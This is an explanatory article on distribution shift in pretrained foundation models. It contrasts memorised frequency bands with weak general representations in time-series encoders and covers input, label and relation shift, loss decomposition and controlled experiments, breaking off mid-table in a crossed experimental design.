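# Distribution shift in pretrained foundation models: memorised bands or poor general representations

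## Pretrained models and the data they have seen

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developers train once on a broad body of data, and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The first round of training is called pretraining. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" and gave as examples BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which relates text to images. Researchers have since built similar models for time series (measurements taken over time, such as hourly temperatures) and for physical simulations. As Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, everyone who builds on a pretrained model inherits its flaws, so a weakness on one type of input can appear in many products at once.

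Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The mismatch can be in the inputs, the labels or the rule that links them. A model's failure under such a shift is not enough by itself to identify the cause. Time series are convenient for studying the cause because much of the difference between two signals can be measured by frequency, which an experimenter can set to any value.

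### Learning from signals without labels

A label is the answer assigned to an input, such as "irregular heartbeat" for a heart monitor trace. Labels cost money because somebody usually has to supply them. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't need them because it creates training tasks from the data itself. BERT, for example, was trained to predict hidden words in ordinary sentences from the words around them.

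The same trick works on signals. Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024), in *MOMENT*, trained a time-series model of that name on windows of 512 successive measurements. The program rescales each window to a common centre and spread, then cuts it into 64 patches of 8 measurements. It picks 30% of the patches at random and swaps each for a placeholder. The network turns every patch into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers in which each patch can draw on the others. From the final lists, a small component draws the whole window again. The program then measures the error on the hidden stretches,

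$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}(x_t-\hat{x}_t)^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden time steps, $x_t$ the true value and $\hat{x}_t$ the reconstruction, and it adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make $L$ smaller.

A network can fill a gap in a regular wave by working out the wave's frequency, amplitude and phase from the visible patches. Researchers pretrain networks in the hope that this sort of knowledge carries over to other tasks. But a network could instead store typical shapes of the waves that are common in the training data. This would fill most gaps in that data just as well, so $L$ would not distinguish the two methods.

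The encoder is the large part of the network that turns the patches into the final lists of numbers, which are its representation of the signal. In the largest version of MOMENT, which has about 385 million weights, each patch becomes 1,024 numbers, so a full window becomes 65,536. The head is the small part that turns this representation into an output, which during pretraining is the reconstructed window. For forecasting, Goswami and colleagues replaced that head with a single layer that computes each future value as a weighted sum of the 65,536 numbers.

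There are three ways to use such a model on a new task:

- Zero-shot use takes the model exactly as pretraining left it. MOMENT can fill gaps this way, since its head already does that, but it needs a newly trained head before it can forecast. Chronos, from Amazon, and TimesFM, from Google, can forecast zero-shot.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay fixed and only a head learns from examples of the new task. If the head is a plain weighted sum, researchers call this linear probing.
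- Full fine-tuning lets all the weights change, the encoder's included.

Training a model's head on the task can greatly improve its score over zero-shot use. Goswami and colleagues blanked out stretches of ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and had MOMENT fill them in. The mean squared error was 0.402 zero-shot and 0.139 after they trained the head on the task, with the same encoder both times. The training part of ETTh1 was in the pretraining data, so the model had already seen similar signals. A bad zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence of a bad encoder.

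Full fine-tuning misleads in the other direction, because a fine-tuned model may succeed thanks to what it learned during fine-tuning. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what the encoder learned in pretraining. Yet full fine-tuning is often needed in practice. According to the NeurIPS workshop *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models*, time series foundation models still require it to be competitive in real use, and light models trained only on labelled data often match them. For finding out what an encoder has learned in pretraining, keeping it frozen and training only a head is more informative.

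### Frequency and the Fourier transform

The simplest signal with a frequency is a sine wave plus a little noise. Researchers often test models on synthetic signals of this kind, as in *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), where each test signal follows

$$x_t=A\sin(2\pi t/P+\phi)+\epsilon_t.$$

Here $A$ is the height of the wave, $P$ its period (the number of steps in one cycle), $\phi$ its starting point and $\epsilon_t$ the noise. In a window of 512 steps, the frequency is $512/P$ cycles per window. A signal with 5 cycles per window has a period of 102.4 steps, and one with 50 cycles has a period of 10.24 steps. One of MOMENT's 8-step patches covers about 8% of a cycle of the slower signal and 78% of a cycle of the faster one.

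The Fourier transform finds these frequencies in a signal that arrives without a formula. It compares the signal with reference waves of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 256 cycles per window:

$$X_k=\sum_{t=0}^{511}x_t\,e^{-2\pi i kt/512}.$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine of $k$ cycles. With both, the size of the result does not depend on where in its cycle the signal starts. If the signal has 5 cycles, its products with the 5-cycle reference wave add up over the window, while its products with any other reference wave cancel out. The squared size $|X_k|^2$ is the power at frequency $k$. Without noise, the slow signal has a single spike of power at $k=5$, and the fast one at $k=50$. The scale stops at 256 because a faster wave would get fewer than two measurements per cycle, too few to identify it.

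The dominant frequency of a signal is the $k$ with the most power, excluding $k=0$, which only records the average level. Real signals usually mix many frequencies, so the dominant frequency leaves out information. For example, the sum of the 5-cycle wave at height 3 and the 50-cycle wave at height 1 has a dominant frequency of 5, because the 5-cycle wave has nine times the power of the other, and this value doesn't show that the 50-cycle wave is present.

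Rhythms with very different frequencies in cycles per second can also have similar frequencies in cycles per window. In hourly weather data, a daily rhythm completes about 21 cycles in a 512-step window. A 10 Hz brain rhythm recorded from the scalp at 256 Hz completes 20. MOMENT receives no information about the sampling rate, so the two rhythms have nearly the same frequency in the encoder's input.

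### Seen and unseen regimes

A regime is a region of the possible inputs defined by a measurable property, such as the frequency of a signal, the style of an image, or the viscosity of a fluid. A band is a regime that forms an interval on one scale, for example signals of 2 to 10 cycles per window. A regime is seen if the pretraining data covered it, and unseen otherwise.

Under these definitions, a new signal can fall in a seen band. Next week's temperatures are not in any training data, but their daily cycle falls in a band that past weather data cover. Data from a new field can also fall in a seen band. *Biological Hallucinations in Time-Series Foundation Models* presents recordings of brain activity (EEG) as a hard case for the two models it tests, Chronos and TimesFM, because such models are pretrained mostly on financial, weather and energy data. EEG is certainly far from those data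 in subject matter. Whether it is also far from them in frequency depends on the sampling rate and the window. Only a comparison of the EEG and pretraining spectra can show this.

Often nobody outside the company that developed a model can compute the spectra of its pretraining data. Some corpora are public, including MOMENT's, but many developers only summarise theirs. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets associated with 22 published models. Only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. The unused share is higher for a single model. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, checked 137 datasets against the documented training sources of several models and found 19 among the sources of Chronos and 132 among those of the first version of Salesforce's Moirai. A claim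 that a dataset is unseen therefore has to specify the model, and it is only as reliable as the documentation of that model's training data.

Dataset names are also an unreliable guide to what a model has seen. Elecdemand, a dataset in a widely used archive, is part of another dataset, Australian Electricity Demand, with every value divided by 1,000. Meyer and colleagues also traced a set of solar-power records that circulates at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly resolution. A 512-step window covers fewer than 4 daily cycles of sunlight in the ten-minute data and about 21 in the hourly data, so the same records can fall in a seen frequency band in one version and an unseen band in the other.

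Exact-match searches miss rescaled or resampled data, and a low error is weak evidence of exposure, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on it. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune a model briefly on the suspect dataset. They treat a fast drop in error with little change in the encoder's weights as a sign of earlier exposure, provided that other models without exposure to the data do not show the same pattern. However, they had to calibrate the method on the same incomplete documentation.

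Another remedy is to test on data recorded after the model's release. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) pairs a well-known competition dataset from 2014 with prices from 2025, which rules out most direct copies. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, went further and started every forecast on 1 January 2026, after the release of all six pretrained models in their comparison. The models could not have memorised those observations, but they could have trained on earlier data of the same type. On weekly Wikipedia page views, the best model, a version of TimesFM, had an error 28% below that of the best classical method. Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data.

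It is less clear how much of that gain comes from familiarity. The TimesFM models ranked ahead of the Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia and by only 0.09 on everything else. Moghadasi and Ghaderi interpret this as an effect of the corpus, though they call it modest and only an association. In their results, Chronos-2's error was also about 26% lower than that of the best classical method on the same weekly series. Either most of the gain has some other source, or Chronos had also seen similar data.

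Related series in the training data can also carry information about a test series. Meyer and colleagues trained two small models from scratch and kept the S&P 500, the American share index, out of both. One model's training data included seven other share indices up to December 2019. The other's included the same indices up to December 2020, and so covered the market crash of early 2020. When tested on the S&P 500 during that crash, the second model had an average error of about 190 points, against 217 for the first.

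Some fields can at least be shown to make up only a small share of the pretraining corpus. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that financial and economic series account for at most 0.09% of pretraining observations in the models whose documentation allows a count, except Sundial, whose own finance collection is 1.02% of its corpus. A small share of an enormous corpus may still be a lot of data. Experimenters can avoid these problems by pretraining a model on synthetic signals, because they choose which bands to include, but such models are usually smaller, and their data simpler, than those used in practice.

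### Did the model learn the bands or the frequency?

Suppose a model does well on signals of 2 to 10 cycles per window, which are plentiful in its pretraining data, and badly on signals of 40 to 60 cycles, which are absent from it. The encoder may have memorised bands, meaning that its features work only in the frequency bands it was trained on. Or it may have a weak general representation that captures frequency poorly everywhere. In that case, the model may do well on the familiar signals because they are easier, or because the task on them depends little on frequency.

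Published tests of what encoders represent leave both possibilities open. Goswami and colleagues fed MOMENT sine waves with frequencies from 1 to 32 and plotted the representations in two dimensions. The points moved in an orderly way as the frequency changed, so Goswami and colleagues concluded that MOMENT captures frequency. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained linear probes on the frozen encoders of MOMENT and Chronos to recover the parameters used to generate each synthetic signal. Trends and sudden jumps in level were comparatively easy to recover, but frequency was among the hardest.

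These results are compatible. A representation can change with frequency even if the frequency can't be recovered from it accurately, and a linear probe misses information that the encoder stores nonlinearly. But neither test depends on which frequencies were in the pretraining data, which is where the two explanations differ. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) comes a little closer to separating them. It uses pure sine waves at fixed frequencies and finds signs that the representation may get worse in some parts of the spectrum. This would support a memorised band if those parts were the ones missing from Chronos's corpus.

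If the encoder has memorised bands, the obvious fix is to add data from the missing bands and leave the design alone. If it represents frequency poorly throughout, more data may change little, and the model or its training objective has to change. *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* argues for the second explanation. EEG combines a strong irregular background with weak rhythms, and training by reconstruction suits that mixture badly. In the mixed signal above, missing the slow wave altogether adds nine times as much to the loss $L$ as missing the fast ripple. Learning the slow wave therefore reduces the loss far more, even when every window in the corpus contains the ripple.

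## Shifts in inputs, in labels and in the link between them

Memorised bands and weak general representations are both faults of the encoder. But a model with a good encoder can still fail on new data, for example because the same inputs now have different labels. To test the encoder, a researcher first has to know whether the inputs, the labels or the link between them changed.

### Three kinds of shift

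Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of each pair, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how common each input is, and $p(y\mid x)$ how likely each label is for a given input. In the other factorisation, $p(y)$ describes how common each label is, and $p(x\mid y)$ what the inputs with that label look like. Suppose that a model classifies machine bearings as worn or sound from their vibrations. Three things can change:

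- Input shift: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A factory runs its machines faster, so fast vibrations become more common, but a given vibration is as likely as before to come from a worn bearing.
- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. An older factory has more worn bearings, but they vibrate like worn bearings elsewhere.
- Relation shift: $p(y\mid x)$ changes. A new type of bearing vibrates fast even when it is sound, so a fast vibration no longer points to wear.

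Input shift is also called covariate shift, and relation shift is also called concept shift or conditional shift. But "conditional shift" is ambiguous. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use it for a change in $p(y\mid x)$, whereas Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, use it for a change in $p(x\mid y)$ while $p(y)$ stays fixed. TAFFY is a foundation model for tables, and its developers create shifts in its pretraining data by resampling the rows of simulated tables. If the chance of picking a row depends only on its label, the result is a label shift. If it depends only on the row's features, the result is an input shift. If it depends on the features differently for each label, $p(x\mid y)$ changes, and usually $p(y\mid x)$ does too.

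The three kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose 10% of bearings are worn, and 80% of worn bearings but only 10% of sound ones vibrate fast. Out of 100 bearings, 8 worn and 9 sound ones vibrate fast, so 47% of the fast-vibrating bearings are worn. If half of the bearings are worn, 40 worn and 5 sound ones vibrate fast, and the figure rises to 89%. This is a pure label shift, but it also changes $p(y\mid x)$. This relation shift is mild because anyone who knows the new share of worn bearings can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it.

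When the input fixes the label exactly, as a clean sine wave fixes its frequency, the relation between them cannot shift. But moving from signals of 2 to 10 cycles per window to signals of 40 to 60 changes both the inputs and the range of the labels. A head trained only on labels up to 10 may then fail even if the encoder represents fast waves perfectly, unless the experimenter standardises the labels within each band.

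With a pretrained model, a researcher can compare new data with both the pretraining data and the head's training data. The pretraining data have no task labels, so the first comparison can cover only $p(x)$. The head's training data have labels, and all three shifts can occur between them and the test data. Suppose someone pretrains an encoder on slow signals, then trains and tests a head on fast ones. Every input is new to the encoder, but there is no shift between the head's training data and its test data. A poor score then can't come from a relation shift, though the task may be hard.

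### Inputs outside the support

Resampling a table changes how often its rows appear but can't produce an input that the table lacked. A distribution's support is the set of inputs that can occur under it, and new data often contain inputs outside the old distribution's support.

In that case, the data can't distinguish input shift from relation shift. Suppose the old factory produced only slow vibrations and the new one produces fast ones, on which the model does badly. If fast vibrations would have meant the same thing in the old factory, this is an input shift. If they would have meant something else, it is a relation shift as well. The old data would be identical in both cases, because $p(y\mid x)$ was never observed for fast vibrations. Labels from the new factory help to train a better model, but they can't distinguish the two cases either, because they show only what fast vibrations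 mean in the new factory.

Researchers usually deal with this by assumption. Ulichney and Coston want to predict how a model will perform somewhere new, such as a different hospital, before anyone there has recorded outcomes. They assume that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both places and that no input is more than some fixed number of times as common in the new place as in the old. If the old data are fully labelled, their formula for the expected loss reduces to a standard reweighting:

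$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell\right].$$

A patient of a type that is three times as common in the new hospital counts three times. If the old hospital never saw a type, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and there is no patient to reweight. If the old hospital did see the type, but it is a thousand times as common in the new one, the formula is still valid, but a handful of old patients may dominate the estimate. Reweighting also assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both hospitals, which, as Ulichney and Coston note, can't be tested directly with the data available before deployment.

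Missing labels can also create an apparent relation shift. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, so its labelled data describe only approved applicants. If loan officers relied on something that isn't in the records, approved applicants may repay more often than rejected ones with the same recorded features. The link between features and repayment then seems to change when the bank applies the model to all applicants, even though it hasn't changed in the population as a whole. Ulichney and Coston's correction for selective labelling requires that the recorded features account for the selection and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. The second condition is another overlap requirement, but within the old data.

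### Splitting up a drop in performance

When the old and new inputs overlap and both datasets have at least some labels, researchers can measure how much each kind of shift lowers a model's performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the model's losses on the inputs that the two datasets share.

Call the training distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ when the label follows the old rule, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss when the label follows the new one. Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ over inputs, with density

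$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This is large where an input is common in both datasets and zero where either of them lacks it. The increase in loss from $P$ to $Q$ is then the sum of three differences:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder mix}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

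The harder-mix term is positive if the inputs that the two datasets share are harder for the model, on average, than its training inputs. The changed-relation term measures the effect of replacing the old labelling rule with the new one while the inputs stay fixed. The unfamiliar-inputs term covers inputs that are more common in the new data than in the shared distribution, including those that never occurred in training.

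Here is an invented example with slow, medium and fast signals, where the training data contain no fast ones:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of new data | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Error rate under the old rule | 10% | 30% | unknown |
| Error rate under the new rule | 10% | 40% | 55% |

The error rate is 15% on the training distribution and 40% on the new data. On the shared distribution, it is 18% under the old relation between inputs and labels and 22% under the new one. So of the 25 points of extra error, 3 come from a harder mix of inputs, 4 from the changed relation and 18 from unfamiliar inputs.

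The method needs overlap between the old and new signals because there is no old error rate to compare with on fast signals, which is why the table marks it "unknown". The changed-relation term has to leave fast signals out, so all the error they add is counted in the term for unfamiliar inputs, whether the encoder represents them badly, the head extrapolates badly or they follow a different rule. If all the new signals were fast, the shared distribution would be empty and there would be nothing to split. The term for unfamiliar inputs matters most for memorised bands, but it can't by itself confirm that bands were memorised.

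The exact figures also depend on the definition of the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative in which $s(x)$ is proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. Under that definition, the same 25 points split into 5, 5 and 15. They report that the choice makes little difference to the qualitative conclusions in practice, and they warn against reading much into how the loss divides between the two input terms.

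Nobody knows $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for real data, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell from the input alone which dataset an example comes from. If the datasets are equally large, its estimated probability that a training example came from the new data is $q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is that example's weight. In the table, a slow training signal gets a weight of 0.25 and a medium one 0.5, and these weights turn the 75:25 training mix into the 60:40 shared mix. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct dataset get almost no weight. If it can do this for nearly all of them, the estimates depend on very few examples.

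Cai and colleagues trained models on census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Much of the drop came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which arose because they had left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland have more education on average, so two people with identical records in the two states had different chances of being employed. After they added education, a new model trained only in West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland. Whether such a shift exists can therefore depend on what the inputs include.

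Two further tests changed the ages in the training data. When Cai and colleagues trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of the drop in accuracy on the general population came from unfamiliar inputs, and retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely too common in the training data, the harder-mix term was larger, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

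The same split works with an encoder's features in place of the raw inputs, but a shift in the inputs alone can then change the relation between features and labels. Suppose an encoder gives 5-cycle and 50-cycle waves the same representation, although their labels differ. The head's best prediction for that representation depends on which wave is more common, so it can change when the mix of waves changes. Cai and colleagues found something similar in satellite images, where the training images predate 2013 and the test images date from 2016 or later. They compared ordinary training with DANN, which trains an encoder so that a classifier can't distinguish the features of old images from those of new ones. DANN reduced the loss from shifted features. But the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew, as can happen when an encoder makes old and new inputs look alike by discarding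 information that distinguishes the labels, and the model did no better on the new images than with ordinary training.

### Experiments that change one factor at a time

Decomposition works backwards from a failure, but an experimenter can also create a shift of a known kind. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, using images whose true label probabilities they could calculate. They trained three image generators, one each on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The generators are normalizing flows, networks made of reversible steps, so they can be run backwards to compute exactly how likely each is to produce a given image. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into the exact probability of each label given the image, $p(y\mid x)$. On images from these generators, the best possible classifier is right 99.77% of the time.

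Khorasani and colleagues then took ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, gave it a new three-class head and trained it on 5,000 generated images. In the training images only, they varied the class proportions and added random noise to the pixels, whose values run from −1 to 1. They evaluated every model on the same 2,000 test images, which had no added noise. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across three runs.

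| Class proportions in training | Noise in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 97.67 ± 0.10% |
| 70/20/10 | None | 97.38 ± 0.20% |
| Equal | 0.05 | 97.58 ± 0.12% |
| Equal | 0.10 | 95.70 ± 0.87% |
| Equal | 0.15 | 76.92 ± 13.02% |
| 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 95.65 ± 1.03% |

The change in class proportions is a label shift by construction, since each generator stayed the same. Performance fell by only 0.3 points, partly because the classes hardly overlap. Going from equal proportions to 70/20/10 changes the odds between the most and least common class by a factor of 7. If an image was 1,000 times as likely to show one animal as the other before the shift, it is still at least 143 times as likely afterwards, so the best guess doesn't change. A label shift of this size would matter much more with the bearings, where many vibrations are ambiguous.

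The noise is close to a pure input shift because it left the animals recognisable. At the highest noise level, the models classified held-out noisy images with 98% accuracy and failed only on clean ones, so a high score on data like the training data did not prevent failure under the shift. The size of this failure is very uncertain because the standard deviation over three runs was 13 points.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its magnitude, but their experiment never puts the two shifts it compares, noise and class imbalance, on a common scale. They measure magnitude by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ, and they describe the two shifts as comparable on this measure. But according to their appendix, the reported divergence covers only the class proportions. With equal classes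 it is about 0.0001 at every noise level, the same as with no noise, so the noise may simply have been the bigger change.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied combinations of shifts on a much larger scale. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets from eight image datasets, and trained more than 100,000 models. Most of the pairs come from datasets in which every image has several annotated attributes. In one of them, dSprites, the label is a shape (square, ellipse or heart), and the object's colour, its size and the background colour also vary. The controlled test sets contain all combinations of attributes equally often, while the training sets have one or more of these defects:

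- With a spurious correlation, an attribute goes together with the label. For instance, squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, except in 1% of the images.
- With low data drift, some values of an attribute are rare, such as red objects.
- With an unseen data shift, some values are missing altogether, such as blue objects.

None of these alters the rule that links an image to its label, because a shape's colour doesn't affect whether it is a square. But for a model that relies on colour, there is a severe relation shift when colour no longer correlates with the label. A classifier that used only colour would correctly label 99% of the training images but only a third of the test images.

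Spurious correlation hurt performance most, followed by unseen values and then rare ones. It hurt more than the other two combined, and adding either of them to it made almost no further difference. Otherwise, combined shifts were usually worse than single ones. This ranking rests mainly on dSprites and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, because they were the only datasets where Jeon and colleagues could keep the training sets nearly the same size across shifts. Those sets had only about 1,080 images for dSprites and 225 for CelebA, so the ranking may not hold for large training sets.

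Unseen values did less harm than a correlation, even though they put some test images outside the support of the training data. A correlation with 1% of exceptions leaves at least some examples of the unusual combinations in the training data. So distance from the training data doesn't determine how badly a model fails. A model that has learned to recognise shapes can cope with a new colour because colour doesn't affect the answer. A new frequency band is harder if the task is to identify the frequency, because the model then has to report the property that is new.

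Pretraining helped across all the shifts. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the average accuracy of the small network ResNet-18 from 62% to 82% on the controlled datasets, and from 54% to 62% on three real-world ones (wildlife cameras, satellite images and tumour slides). Jeon and colleagues also tested seven models that combine vision and language, from CLIP to GPT-4o, without training them on the task. These averaged 82% on the controlled datasets but only 32% on the real-world ones. Some of their errors came from the wording of the prompt. On dSprites, rewording it raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.5, from 49% to 86% with the same images and weights.

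### When inputs and labels change together: Sentiment140

Real-world datasets rarely allow such clean comparisons. Sentiment140 is a collection of tweets from 2009 for training models to tell positive messages from negative ones. Its training set has 1.6 million tweets, which were labelled automatically. The creators searched for tweets with emoticons, labelled those with a smiling face positive and those with a sad face negative, and then deleted the emoticons. For the test set, people read 359 tweets about chosen subjects and labelled them by hand.

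The inputs differ because people who use emoticons write about different things and in a different style. The labelling rule also differs. Training labels are based on the emoticon the author typed, while test labels are based on a reader's judgement of the words, and the two can disagree. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, found a training tweet that announces another SARS outbreak but is labelled "positive", presumably because the smile was sarcastic. Some tweets contain only another user's name once the emoticon is removed. The usual preprocessing replaces every name with the same placeholder, so these tweets become identical but have opposite labels.

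Vargas and colleagues ran tweets from both sets through six pretrained language models and plotted the representations in two dimensions. The two sets were visibly separate in five of the six plots. They then trained a linear classifier on GPT-2's representations of 400 tweets to tell which set a tweet came from, and it was right for 91% of new tweets. This accuracy means that the two sets have little in common. Cai and colleagues use the same sort of classifier for their weights.

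A classifier on top of an untrained GPT-2, with random weights, was right 87% of the time, so the result with the pretrained model doesn't show that pretraining taught GPT-2 to detect the shift. Most of the difference must lie in surface features that survive a random network, such as particular words or the length of a tweet. The classifier is also not given the sentiment labels, so it can show that $p(x)$ changed but not whether $p(y\mid x)$ did.

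The accuracies on the sentiment task itself are harder to interpret:

| What Vargas and colleagues trained | Sentiment labels | Accuracy on hand-labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 20,000 automatic | 78.7% |
| Head only | 300 by hand | 86.3% |
| Whole model | 20,000 automatic | 84.1% |
| Whole model, then a new head | 20,000 automatic, then 300 by hand | 84.7% |

Vargas and colleagues emphasise that training a head on a frozen encoder with 300 suitable tweets beat full fine-tuning on 20,000 unsuitable ones, and they argue that fine-tuning on the automatic labels harms the model. The first claim fits the table, but the evidence of harm is weak. The fair comparison is between the two heads trained on the same 300 hand-labelled tweets, one on the original encoder and one on the fine-tuned encoder. Their scores differ by 1.6 points, little more than one standard error. Each run also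 tested these heads on only 59 tweets, so a single tweet changes a run's score by 1.7 points.

The two frozen-encoder results give a cleaner comparison because only the head's training data differ. The 7.6-point gap between them therefore comes from those data, but it could be due to differences in the inputs, the labelling rule or both.

The automatic labels may also explain why the head trained on them scored 78.7% on the hand-labelled test set but only 76.4% on held-out tweets from its own training set. Models usually do better on data like their training data. Vargas and colleagues suspect that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to GPT-2's pretraining text, which would make the gap an effect of pretraining exposure. A simpler possibility is that no model can predict the automatic labels very well, because a tweet's words often don't reveal which emoticon went with them. Hand-labelling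 a sample of the training tweets would help decide between these explanations, because it would change the labelling rule but not the inputs. If accuracy on that sample rose well above 76%, the problem would lie in the automatic labels rather than the encoder.

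## Memorised bands and weak general representations: what each predicts

To compare the two explanations, a researcher has to measure how good an encoder is in one band while minimising the influence of the head, the label range and the band's difficulty. One way is to find the best head for the frozen encoder in that band and compare the resulting error with a reference model's error on the same signals.

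### Excess error in a band

Suppose the task is to read a signal's frequency from the representation that an encoder $\phi$ gives it. In each band $b$, the experimenter rescales the frequencies to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that always guessing the average gives an error of 1 in every band. The error of the best head is

$$e_b(\phi)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_b\big[(y-f(\phi(x)))^2\big],$$

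where $y$ is the rescaled frequency, $\mathcal F$ is the set of allowed heads (all weighted sums, for instance) and $\mathbb E_b$ is the average over signals in the band. Each band has its own head, so no head has to predict labels outside its training range. The reference error $r_b$ is the lowest error that a network of the same design can reach when its encoder is also free to learn from labelled signals in the band. The excess error is the difference:

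$$u_b(\phi)=e_b(\phi)-r_b.$$

The two explanations then make different predictions:

- Under a memorised band, the excess error is small in the band that the pretraining data covered and large elsewhere. If the experimenter pretrains the same network on a different band, the small error moves to that band.
- Under a weak general representation, the excess error is large in every band, whichever band the pretraining data covered.

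*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) uses the same difference for image encoders and calls it the representation usability error. The paper separates this from errors caused by a network design that can't do the task, too few labelled examples for the head, and too few pretraining examples. Both explanations count as usability errors. An encoder with a memorised band would still fail on fast signals even after pretraining on unlimited slow ones. The total usability error therefore can't distinguish the explanations, but its pattern across bands can.

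The head needs plenty of labelled examples. Dubois and colleagues compared two image encoders, SwAV and MSN. With all the labels in ImageNet, a linear head was right 76% of the time on SwAV and 74% on MSN. With three labelled images per class, it was right 37% of the time on SwAV and 63% on MSN. A researcher with few labels would have concluded that SwAV's representation was much worse, but the gap came from how many examples a head needs to use it. This problem is easy to avoid with synthetic signals, because we can generate as many labelled examples as the head needs.

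The excess error also depends on the choice of $\mathcal F$, so it describes an encoder together with a type of head. A linear head measures whether frequency is linearly accessible. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* points out that a model's score on its final task does not establish this.

### Bands that are hard for any model

A third possibility is that one band is harder for every model, whatever the encoder saw in pretraining. Neural networks tend to fit slowly varying patterns before fast ones, which is called spectral bias. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), mathematicians have proved this for very wide two-layer networks. The proofs concern how fast the network's output varies as its input changes, not the frequency of an input signal. But *FreIE* (2025) found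 a similar bias in every time-series model it compared except TimesNet. These were ordinary forecasting models rather than foundation models, so the bias may not come from pretraining, and a foundation model could do badly on fast signals even with no gap in its pretraining data.

The reference error is meant to detect this. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world datasets for studying distribution shift, makes the same argument for comparing models on the same test data. In one of its tasks, models find the heads of wheat plants in photographs. A model trained on European fields may do worse on North American ones because they look different, or because the wheat there grows more densely and is harder to count whatever the model was trained on. On the same North American test images, models trained on European images scored 49.6% and models trained on a mixture from both continents scored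 63.3%. Because the test images were the same, their difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point difference.

In another dataset, *WILDS* found the opposite. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between parts of the city, but training a model on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The groups with the worst results made up more than 90% of the data, so the models had plenty of examples of them. *WILDS* suggests that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

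### The crossed design

An experimenter can separate all three possibilities by pretraining one copy of a network on band A and another on band B, then testing each on both. Let A be signals of 2 to 10 cycles per window and B signals of 40 to 60. The two copies should have the same design and the same number of pretraining signals. The errors in this table are invented:

| Explanation | Model | Error on A | Error on B |
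|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised band | Pretrained on A | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| | Pretrained on B | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| | Reference | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Weak general representation | Pretrained on A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | Pretrained on B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| | Reference | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B is harder for any model | Pretrained on A | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| | Pretrained on B | 0.05 | 0.40 |
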